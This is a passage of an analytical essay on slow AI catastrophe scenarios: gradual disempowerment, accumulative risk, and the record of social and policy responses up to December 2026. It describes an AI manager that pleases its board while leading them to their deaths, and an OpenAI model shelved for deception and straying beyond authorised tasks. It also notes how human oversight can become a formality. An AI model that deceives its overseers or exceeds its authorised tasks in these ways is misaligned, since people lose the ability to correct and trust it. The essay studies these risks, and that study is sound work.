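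Critch also argued that alignment is a matter of degree and that small imperfections compound, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors accumulate uncorrected, and whether owners would correct them is in dispute. Christiano disagreed that the AI manager in Critch's account was only slightly imperfect. He considers it a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy from day to day while knowing that its actions will lead to the board's deaths.

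They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He compared an owner who reinvests 95 percent of their income with an economy that reinvests 99 percent on average, and guessed that the owner's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by about 31 percent. Either way, the owner would be thousands of times richer and could easily pay for food and clean air.

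But people now save much less than 95 percent. In the same simple model, someone who reinvests a quarter of their income becomes only 1.8 times as rich while a rival who reinvests everything becomes ten times as rich. The first person's relative power would fall severely, but they would still not starve unless the rival bought up the farmland.

Critch thought ignoring human values would give a larger advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency slowly gains influence, and its fully automated companies help the whole culture pull ahead. The other culture copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to make the leaders negotiate. Christiano asked why this group would outgrow people who cared about human welfare but also invested for the future, and he never got an example that satisfied him.

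Shulman sided with Christiano, arguing that a few governments could force companies to slow down and could afford the cost. The United States, its allies and China control a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI and computing industries. Loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them along with everyone else. He thought the leaders' motive would resemble the fear that has prevented nuclear war more than the concern for distant strangers that climate policy requires. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers.

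If AI really is loyal, Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument. In Critch's story, boards, governments and their advisers must all miss or ignore a danger to their own lives for years. His 2024 post avoids part of this objection by supposing that some owners do not care whether humanity survives. But then the majority who do care must be unable to stop them, which again depends on how fast the minority's companies can outgrow everyone else's.

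Suppose the indifferent minority starts with 5 percent of all wealth. To own half of it, their wealth would have to grow about 16 percent a year relative to everyone else's for twenty years, or about 34 percent a year for ten. With an advantage of 2 percent a year, it would take about 150 years. A minority could do great damage with less than half the world's wealth, but a small advantage would be too slow for Critch's timetable, and he does not provide evidence for a large one.

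Another commenter concluded from the exchange that a slower takeoff would reduce the danger from competition, because a slow catastrophe requires people to keep missing opportunities to coordinate. But the commenter thought it would reduce this danger much less than the danger from a single rogue system. This seems right, since extra time does not by itself change what each company gains by automating.

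### Automating and emitting

Critch and Russell compare the AI industry with the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. They warn that an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly, and potentially much faster.

Suppose that each of 1,000 companies can gain $10 million a year by removing its human checks, and that each removal does $50 million of harm, spread evenly across all 1,000. A company that removes its checks bears only $50,000 of the harm it causes, so it comes out almost $10 million ahead. If all 1,000 do it, each suffers $50 million of harm for a gain of at most $10 million. A company that is the only one to keep its checks gives up the $10 million and still suffers nearly all the harm. The same reasoning applies to a country that gives up coal before its neighbours.

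Substitutes have made the climate problem easier. A country can replace a coal plant with solar panels and batteries and still have electricity, sometimes for less money. The obvious substitute for an automated manager is a human one, but companies automated because human managers were slower and more expensive. The closest equivalent to clean energy would be AI that served people's interests at little extra cost. Christiano expects the extra cost to be low if researchers can solve alignment, in which case companies would lose much less by showing restraint. Nobody has yet shown that the most capable systems can be built this way.

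Human control is also harder to monitor than carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and inspectors can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but there is no such unit for human control. A company could keep a human director who approved whatever the software proposed, and an outsider might not be able to tell that the software was making the decisions. Large computing centres are easier to find. Critch and Russell suggest that companies could report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money, and cite a proposal to the United States Senate for mandatory reports on clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips. These reports would show how much computing a company did but not whether people still directed the company.

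The private gain from defecting may be larger for AI too, and it can compound. In the production web, one company develops engineering software that improves the management software, whereas burning coal this year does not make next year's coal more productive. Part of the gain comes from taking business from slower rivals, so companies would be most tempted to break an agreement to limit automation when everyone else was keeping to it. Rules in only some countries might cause automated companies to move elsewhere, a problem that also affects carbon taxes.

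AI policy has two advantages over climate policy. Governments would have fewer parties to control, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and AI systems, while billions of people and millions of businesses burn fossil fuels. And if Shulman is right, leaders who acted would be protecting their own lives rather than people in the next century. These advantages are greatest early, before the technology spreads and while leaders still have reliable advice. Later, cheap substitutes and reliable monitoring would matter more, and climate policy is well ahead on both.

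### The four questions for the production web

People would see the automation early but not the harm. They would notice lower prices and generous retirement packages, and a court that judged companies by their prices would find nothing wrong. As a possible warning sign, statisticians could track the share of the economy's output that never reaches a human buyer, though some of that output would be ordinary investment. Critch and Russell want an institution that regularly assesses whether people can still shut down or redirect the automated economy.

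Several remedies have been sketched, but none has been tested against this danger. Christiano would focus on making each AI loyal to its user, and Critch on helping companies and countries agree on limits. Critch also wants to strengthen industries that serve only people, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping their customers alive. He founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. A commenter asked how people would sustain such industries without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that people would have to keep some of that power, so his remedy has to be in place before they lose too much of it.

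Whether governments can still act depends on who controls the machines. Governments that kept loyal armies and honest advisers could still close factories, as Shulman expects. In one of Critch's versions, governments find that closing them would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so they do nothing.

Late action could still prevent extinction as long as people could physically stop the companies and had enough land left to feed themselves. But a shutdown would cause severe shortages, because the companies would by then be producing most of the food, power and medicine. Each year of delay would make those shortages worse and give voters more reason to put off a shutdown.

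## Small harms that add up to a sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), describes a catastrophe that doesn't require the extreme competence of the automated companies in Critch's story. Ordinary AI systems do limited damage in many parts of society for years, until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

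Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if it would come as an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything, including people, to make more. She calls a risk accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

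In the decisive case, the damage has one source and reaches nearly every part of society at once. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage a few sectors, and the problems combine because the sectors depend on one another. None of these systems has to seek power or be cleverer than a person. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that widespread use of AI could make society fragile even if technical obstacles kept AI from ever becoming superintelligent. This risk would therefore remain if takeoff were slow or never happened.

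Kasirzadeh also wants to connect researchers who worry about existential risk with those who study the social harms of AI. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries about existential risk were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on social harms. Kasirzadeh thinks social harms could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

Accumulative risk is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to systems that keep working, while in Kasirzadeh's scenario the systems break down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in almost the same words as Kasirzadeh, but its example, in which people lose their jobs to AI until they cannot afford to live, has no triggering event.

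### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. It combines five kinds of harm, which she describes mostly separately, leaving the reader to infer some of the links between them.

The first harm in the scenario is manipulation. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public information so unreliable that reasoned debate is almost impossible, and each successful deception makes people easier to deceive again. Such a society would struggle to agree that any other problem was real.

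Security worsens at the same time. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. People can no longer tell whether a document is genuine or a message came from a friend, so they would trust an official warning less.

Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens more closely. Citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and trust in institutions falls. The authorities would then find it harder to get people to cooperate in an emergency.

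In this scenario, economic disruption leaves society with fewer resources to absorb further shocks. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Plans for a universal basic income fall short because companies resist the taxes that would fund it. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc.

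The remaining harm is the violation of rights. Constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling make people afraid to dissent. Open criticism is one way a society discovers its mistakes, so losing it makes all the other harms harder to correct.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Riots begin, and years of disinformation hinder attempts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that civilisation might never recover.

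By her own account, a modest shock should be enough to cause a collapse once society is fragile. But a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A smaller trigger would have been a better illustration, because the collapse would then clearly have depended on the years of accumulated damage.

### Which part is the onset?

The build-up in this scenario lasts more than a decade, but the collapse might take only days or weeks. Someone who treats the build-up as the onset may want to discount the scenario as much as climate change, while someone who treats the blackout as the onset will not discount it. Treating the blackout as the onset fits Ord's usage better, since he reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event.

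The time available to respond depends on how early in the build-up people recognise the danger, not on whether the build-up or the collapse is called the catastrophe. The imaginary society has a 6 percent chance of success in each year that it tries. If the damage begins in 2028 and people recognise it immediately, they have twelve years before 2040 and fail 48 percent of the time. If they recognise it in 2035, they fail 73 percent of the time. If they don't take it seriously until the collapse begins, they will almost certainly fail to prevent it.

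Vredenburgh uses the model of a financial crisis to give a reason to expect that people will recognize a slow AI catastrophe late. For decades, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did little harm and did not lead to stricter rules. The banking system coped with shocks until reserves fell below a certain level. Its remaining strength hid the danger, which made it harder for people to learn from early failures, the usual reason slow dangers seem safer.

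Years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose the damage has left a society unable to withstand a shock that has a 5 percent chance of occurring in any year. The society would have a 60 percent chance of getting through the next ten years without that shock, and if it did, many people would conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated. Kasirzadeh also expects partial recoveries, which would strengthen that impression.

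A slow build-up can also end suddenly in other scenarios. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply to Vredenburgh that AI systems might gain power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

Vredenburgh thinks that even a cautious government might never find the right moment to act. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, governments should not choose a policy with a large enough chance of very serious harm. If a government forbade anything with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new use of AI added a 0.01 percent chance, it would approve every use, even though 200 of them together would carry a risk of about 2 percent.

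Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem. But they argue that a government applying the principle properly would eventually have to ban further development. Each year of AI use makes society more dependent on it, which makes later uses harder to refuse, and the government should count that effect as part of the harm. This is a good answer in theory, but they acknowledge that it may be difficult in practice to tell when the risk has crossed the limit.

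### Climate thresholds and social thresholds

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, because each emission is trivial but the total may not be. In structure, accumulative risk is most like a climate tipping point.

The danger is easier to measure in the climate case than in the AI case. Some models predict that ocean clouds would break up at a certain carbon dioxide concentration. That threshold is uncertain, but scientists can estimate how far the present concentration is from it. Nobody knows how to add up AI harms as different as a faked video, a hacked refrigerator and a lost job. Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to other research and lists finding early warning signals as an open problem.

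Social thresholds, unlike those in the ocean, can also move when people hear forecasts about them. Customers who hear that their bank may fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, while a government that hears the same forecast can rescue the bank.

Banking also shows that people can sometimes measure social fragility. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have made more use of stress tests, which estimate whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar measures of how vulnerable other social systems are to AI. Engineers could probably test a power grid or a hospital network this way, because they can specify what counts as failure, but public trust would be much harder to test.

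Some critics may find the accumulative model too complicated to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how the world works and shows what to monitor. That is fair, but people would also need to know which measurements should worry them.

### From disruption to irreversible collapse

The scenario's last step, that the collapse would be irreversible, is the hardest to justify. Kasirzadeh explains why recovery would be difficult, but not why it would be impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a recovered civilisation would not need today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity to give people a viable future. The collapse would be irreversible only if survivors everywhere were permanently unable to rebuild even that capacity.

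The historical evidence is stronger for the earlier steps. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) summarise more than 150 crises from the past 4,000 years in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis lessons from history*, a brief for the European finance forum SUERF. In the vast majority of these crises, many people died and critical institutions failed. In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) argue that a society's existing structures can help it adapt to a shock or can undermine collective action and lead to collapse. This fits Kasirzadeh's view that earlier damage matters as well as the trigger.

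But populations often recover even when institutions fail. Radiocarbon dates from sixteen regions show 154 population downturns over the past 30,000 years. Activity fell by more than half in only about a third of them. In 40 percent, it was back to at least 90 percent of its earlier level by the end of the downturn. Downturns with both environmental and cultural causes were not significantly deeper than the others, and recovery from them was not significantly weaker. Populations that had more frequent downturns tended to withstand them better.

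These figures are reassuring about combined shocks, with some reservations. The median downturn lasted 98 years. Radiocarbon dates roughly indicate how many people were active in a region, but not whether those people kept their laws or their medicine. People moving in from elsewhere could also have helped a region recover, which would be impossible after a global collapse.

Kasirzadeh defends her view with a similar point. She grants that earlier collapses did not end humanity, but argues that modern societies are so closely connected that a failure in one region can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did.

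Connections between systems can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose that five essential systems each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a given decade. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on the same AI model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so someone who looked only at averages would miss the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki note that shared causes can produce simultaneous failures even if no failure causes another.

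Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, found a related pattern among 228 Indigenous populations in Brazil. If people's fortunes were independent, the growth rate of a population 100 times larger would be about ten times steadier. In the census data it was only about three times steadier, which Hamilton and Walker attribute to people sharing the same food supplies, diseases and failed harvests. Half the census counts were of 414 people or fewer, so the result is weak evidence about a civilisation of eight billion.

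Connections therefore help explain how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. Covid-19 disrupted almost every country, yet vaccines were available within a year and most economies were growing again in 2021. Connected countries can also help one another recover. Kasirzadeh's scenario leaves out much of this, and *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes the danger worse.

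War could make the damage permanent, particularly a war fought with nuclear or engineered biological weapons. AI would have made the war more likely and recovery harder, but most of the deaths would come from the weapons. The chance of permanent collapse would depend largely on whether people could recover from such a war, which Kasirzadeh's model does not help much to answer. She gives no probability for her scenario, though she sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a decisive catastrophe.

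### The four questions for accumulative risk

People would see many of the individual harms early but might not see them adding up. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons: no dramatic event attracts attention, other causes are always present, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, but together they could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. A safety test of single replies would find nothing wrong. If the person became isolated, it would be unclear whether the assistant had caused this or the person had turned to it because they were already alone.

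Several of the separate harms have known remedies. Power companies can keep manual backups, and governments can limit surveillance and support people who lose their jobs. These measures would be worthwhile even if no collapse was coming, though nobody knows how much would be enough to prevent one. Kasirzadeh also proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share what they found, as financial regulators do when they track risks across the banking system.

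People would become less able to act, because the harm in this scenario is a loss of resilience. But they would keep control of their machines and institutions for longer than in Critch's story or in gradual disempowerment. For example, even a distrusted government could order a power company to install backups.

People could prevent the collapse by acting at any time before the trigger, even late, but nobody would know when the trigger was coming. Some repairs might take months, while rebuilding public trust could take a generation. After the trigger, people would still have a chance to recover. Judging by the historical evidence, that chance is a stronger reason than the slow build-up to doubt that the collapse would be permanent.

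## Whether society responds in time, on the record up to December 2026

In every slow scenario, people have years to correct a growing problem and fail to. Some critics find that hard to believe. Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people who lose out will fight back. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by December 2026 there were four years of evidence for testing both arguments.

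### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a technology from using it. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms adopt the products, and industries reorganise around them. Only the first stage moves at the speed of AI research. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came from rebuilding factories around production lines and training workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, even if the methods improve very quickly.

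They also think the consequences of mistakes will slow the handover of decisions to AI. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error on busy roads. A company that lets AI do large tasks unsupervised risks expensive errors, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a "natural check against ceding too much control". They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and monitoring the results. They accept that AI could worsen inequality, surveillance and the decline of democracy, but think such harms are unlikely to be existential. Their analysis excludes military AI.

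Competition might weaken this check. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that steamboat companies and meatpackers also neglected safety until regulators made them bear the costs. But they also give the less encouraging example of social media. Researchers still dispute how much harm it has done, and regulators have been slow to act on it, whereas a crash is fairly easy to blame on a faulty vehicle. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to attribute, so by this reasoning regulators might respond to it late.

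Slow institutions can also delay the response. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) mentions that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. An agency that needs fifteen years to start using AI may need just as long to learn to regulate it. Slow adoption therefore makes people safer only if it lengthens the response window by more than slow institutions lengthen the response lag.

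Narayanan and Kapoor have since attached conditions to their view. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI automates AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, but wrote that institutions need serious reform and that slowing change can gain time. They also reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. This qualifies METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, but the discontinuity Narayanan allows for no longer looks remote. The 2025 guide adds that if its authors are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

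### Why slow adoption might not be enough

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electric motors replaced muscle power, but people still decided what to make. A technology that took over those decisions could take forty years to spread and still leave people with much less influence than electricity did.

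The protection that AI's unreliability provides may also fade. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, cites a test of real tax work in which the best models were right 78 percent of the time on one attempt but right five times in a row only 29 percent of the time. He thinks this unreliability makes an AI takeover unlikely for now, since a takeover would require AI to carry out long plans without failing. But companies want reliable AI, and he expects most of them to get it by rebuilding human work around what AI does well. He worries that these handovers will be hard to reverse.

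A simple calculation shows how the check depends on reliability. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error on a fraction ε of its steps, independently each time, and a company will accept a 10 percent chance of failure before a person looks at the work. The number of steps *n* it can allow is given by:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.9, so n ≈ 0.105 / ε

| Errors per step | Steps between human checks |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 10 |
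| 0.1% | About 105 |
| 0.01% | About 1,050 |

Each tenfold improvement in reliability lets the company drop about nine in ten of its checks. Fear of mistakes therefore limits the use of unreliable AI, but gradual disempowerment is mostly a worry about AI that works well.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes what could happen next inside an institution. Managers cut human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive compared with software. People then get out of practice at making the decisions, so they find it harder to challenge the software, and further delegation looks sensible. Eventually they can no longer contest the arrangement at all.

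Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either the approval becomes a formality or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which take less time. These measures are sensible, but they require people who still understand the work well enough to judge an audit.

### Protest and conflict

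Jedlička's main complaint about Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* is that in both, society slides towards disaster with almost no opposition. He gives historical reasons to expect some. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

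Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies, so he finds a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely than outcomes that vary by country. People might also react before the most capable AI exists. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that begins because people expect such AI, and then changes or stops its development.

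He is right that decades without serious opposition would be strange. But his examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and mechanisation continued. British workers won better conditions over most of the following century through unions, strikes and votes, when employers still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore add protest to their scenario without changing its ending, as long as AI removes the need for workers and soldiers that made earlier protests effective.

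Jedlička himself lists forces that work against reversal. Early choices can be hard to undo, as with Britain's 1846 choice of a standard railway gauge. People may also grow attached to AI and defend it. In one experiment he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak.

Conflict could also add to the danger. Jedlička imagines two hostile camps, people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced. He accepts that a government that suppressed a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, or permanently. Unrest would give a government a new reason to buy surveillance systems and autonomous weapons, which in Kulveit's scenario free a state from needing its citizens' consent. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since escaping earlier technological traps does not guarantee that societies will escape this one.

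### How much people have delegated

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. This counts somewhat against the natural check, because the engineers there know the systems' faults better than almost anyone and have delegated the work anyway. But software is a favourable case for delegation, since programmers can test it easily and undo a bad change. AI can also write most of the code while people still decide what to build and whether to release it.

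Companies elsewhere have been more cautious. Pan and colleagues surveyed and interviewed more than a hundred people who were building AI agents for real use. Of the deployed agents they could measure, 68 percent take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and nearly half take fewer than five. Three-quarters of the teams rely mainly on people to check the agents' work. These findings are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present. The designers chose these limits because they could not rely on the agents, so they will probably relax them as reliability improves. That may take a while. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in ability had made them only slightly more reliable.

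The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

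That caution is justified. The decline began about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their offices around it. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued. AI could still have contributed much more to the recent shortfall than to the early one.

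The jobs disappeared because companies hired fewer people, rather than through layoffs. This matters for Jedlička's argument because graduates who never get an interview may not know that a job has disappeared, and they lack the colleagues to organise with and the employer to blame that workers laid off together have. Jedlička points out that the public's view of who is responsible can matter more than the true cause, so a movement against AI could grow even if AI had done little of the damage.

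Call centre work is one of the occupations most exposed to chatbots. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It found that the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

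The decline is about 1.9 percent a year, a rate at which employment would take about 36 years to halve. But the Philippine industry association told *The Straits Times* that its contact-centre and business-process firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so some of the work may have moved between countries.

Together, the job figures fit slow adoption better than sudden replacement. But they measure employment, and people's influence can change separately. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and some who stay employed may only approve whatever the software proposes. The share of major company decisions that AI makes, one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggested, would be more informative than any of these figures.

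### What people have done about it

Four responses from the second half of 2026 show how voters, governments and companies have reacted so far.

| Response | What prompted it | How long it took | Whether it binds | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local votes against data centres | Utility bills, water use, air pollution | Nearly four years from ChatGPT's release | At most, within one locality | Local costs |
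| Audit deadlines for six AI companies | A voluntary accord with the White House | Three months from signature to deadline | No | Weak safety controls |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | A few months from opening to demands for testimony | Companies must answer | Harm to consumers |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | It came before release | Only by the company's own standards | Deceptive or disobedient AI |

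On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states considered 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are the best recent evidence for Jedlička's view, because ordinary people organised against part of the AI industry and won.

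The voters rejected buildings rather than the delegation of decisions, and developers can look for sites elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries, largely because its safety effects were local, and that the backlash severely limited its growth. If enough towns refused data centres, they could still slow AI in the same way, whatever their reasons.

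The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines were still ahead in early December, so the Accord was still only a promise. Good auditors could catch poor security or careless testing, but they would be unlikely to find out whether people were losing influence over the economy, because a company can have excellent controls and still help its customers replace their staff.

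The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act within months because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, in an inquiry that began in the summer. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models, but by December the Commission had only sought information.

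OpenAI's decision was the most relevant to the dangers in Christiano's stories. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision showed that people could still stop a product at a laboratory where AI writes most of the code. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Better test results for a later model would not show whether OpenAI had removed the cause of the deception or only its visible signs, a worry Christiano and Yudkowsky share.

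None of these responses targeted a gradual loss of human influence. They show that people notice harms from AI and can act on them fairly quickly, at least when the harm raises people's bills or produces a bad test result. A harm that doesn't raise bills and has no agreed test would be harder to notice and act on.

### Lessons from climate policy

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career persuading people to care about climate change, explains why responses might follow this pattern. For years, campaigners presented graphs and frightening forecasts, which often led to denial or helplessness. People paid more attention to effects on their own lives, such as school days lost to heat. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of respondents worried about job losses and only 27 percent about AI escaping human control. At a United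 Nations meeting on AI, an appeal about children received the loudest applause.

If that is how public pressure works, a movement about jobs or electricity bills may be the most realistic route to limits on AI. How much it would help against disempowerment depends on its demands. Keeping people in jobs where they make real decisions would address the problem directly, but generous compensation for lost jobs could leave them just as dispensable.

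The essay also warns against waiting for a crisis. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistani floods of 2022 led to change in proportion to the problem. The essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive movement and a set of ready ideas at the same time. People were shocked by a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but they were then told it had been a test with the safeguards deliberately off, and the news moved on. The essay concludes that AI policy has plenty of ideas but lacks a broad movement, though the data-centre votes might be the start of one.

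Climate policy also offers a lesson about adaptation. In 1992 Al Gore, the American politician and climate campaigner, said it was a kind of laziness to believe that people could adapt to almost anything. He had changed his mind by 2008, but by then adaptation had been short of money and attention for many years. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, now urge governments to prepare society for advanced AI as well as trying to control who builds it, because control gets harder as the number of developers grows.

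The speeds of the responses to AI and climate change are hard to compare because the result depends on the starting date. Measured from Hinton's warnings of May 2023, the White House Accord took three years and four months. Governments agreed on a climate treaty only two years after the first IPCC report, and that treaty involved most of the world's countries rather than one government and a few companies. So AI policy has not clearly been faster at reaching a first agreement. However, the climate treaty set no binding limits on emissions, and they kept rising for decades, so a quick first agreement is a poor guide to how long effective action will take.

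The ozone layer is a more hopeful precedent. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it, scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on binding cuts in 1987. Effective action came thirteen years after the warning but only two years after the hole was reported. It helped that few companies made the gases and that substitutes could soon be developed.

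According to the climate essay, arguing for restraint will probably be harder with AI than with fossil fuels, because AI, unlike fossil fuels, has been promoted as a way to cure cancer. The essay also argues against assuming that China won't help, since China refused binding climate targets for years and now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels.

### The four questions for the record so far

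Some of the delegation is visible early, but it is hard to tell where it will lead. A slow, harmless transition and the early stage of gradual disempowerment would probably both produce a few years of weak hiring, cautious use of AI agents and angry local politics. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation partly to measure how AI spreads and how it affects institutions, which should help distinguish the two if the measurements start early enough.

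People disagree about the remedy partly because measures against one danger can worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society more resilient, for instance by protecting the free press and fair labour markets. They also want to keep powerful AI widely available so that no one can monopolise it, but they acknowledge that this would be dangerous if superintelligent AI could escape control. Restricting AI to a few developers might reduce that danger, but it would concentrate power in the companies and governments that people would most need to hold to account.

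People have so far kept the ability to act. Voters won, an agency compelled companies to answer it, and a company cancelled a release. But four years is too short to show whether this ability will last. For example, the two invented societies each lose 3 percentage points of influence a year before any response, but one stabilises and the other loses everything because its response weakens along with its influence.

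| Time since the erosion began | Society that stabilises | Society that loses everything |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 90% | 90% |
| 20 years | 74% | 69% |

After four years the two societies differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too little to measure. Even after twenty years, a statistician who had perfect data on only the second society might expect it to level off.

The record contains almost no evidence about late action. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they lose it permanently, and events since 2022 are mainly evidence about the first. OpenAI could easily shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because no customer depended on it. No country has yet tried to remove AI from a tax office or hospital system that has relied on it for thirty years.
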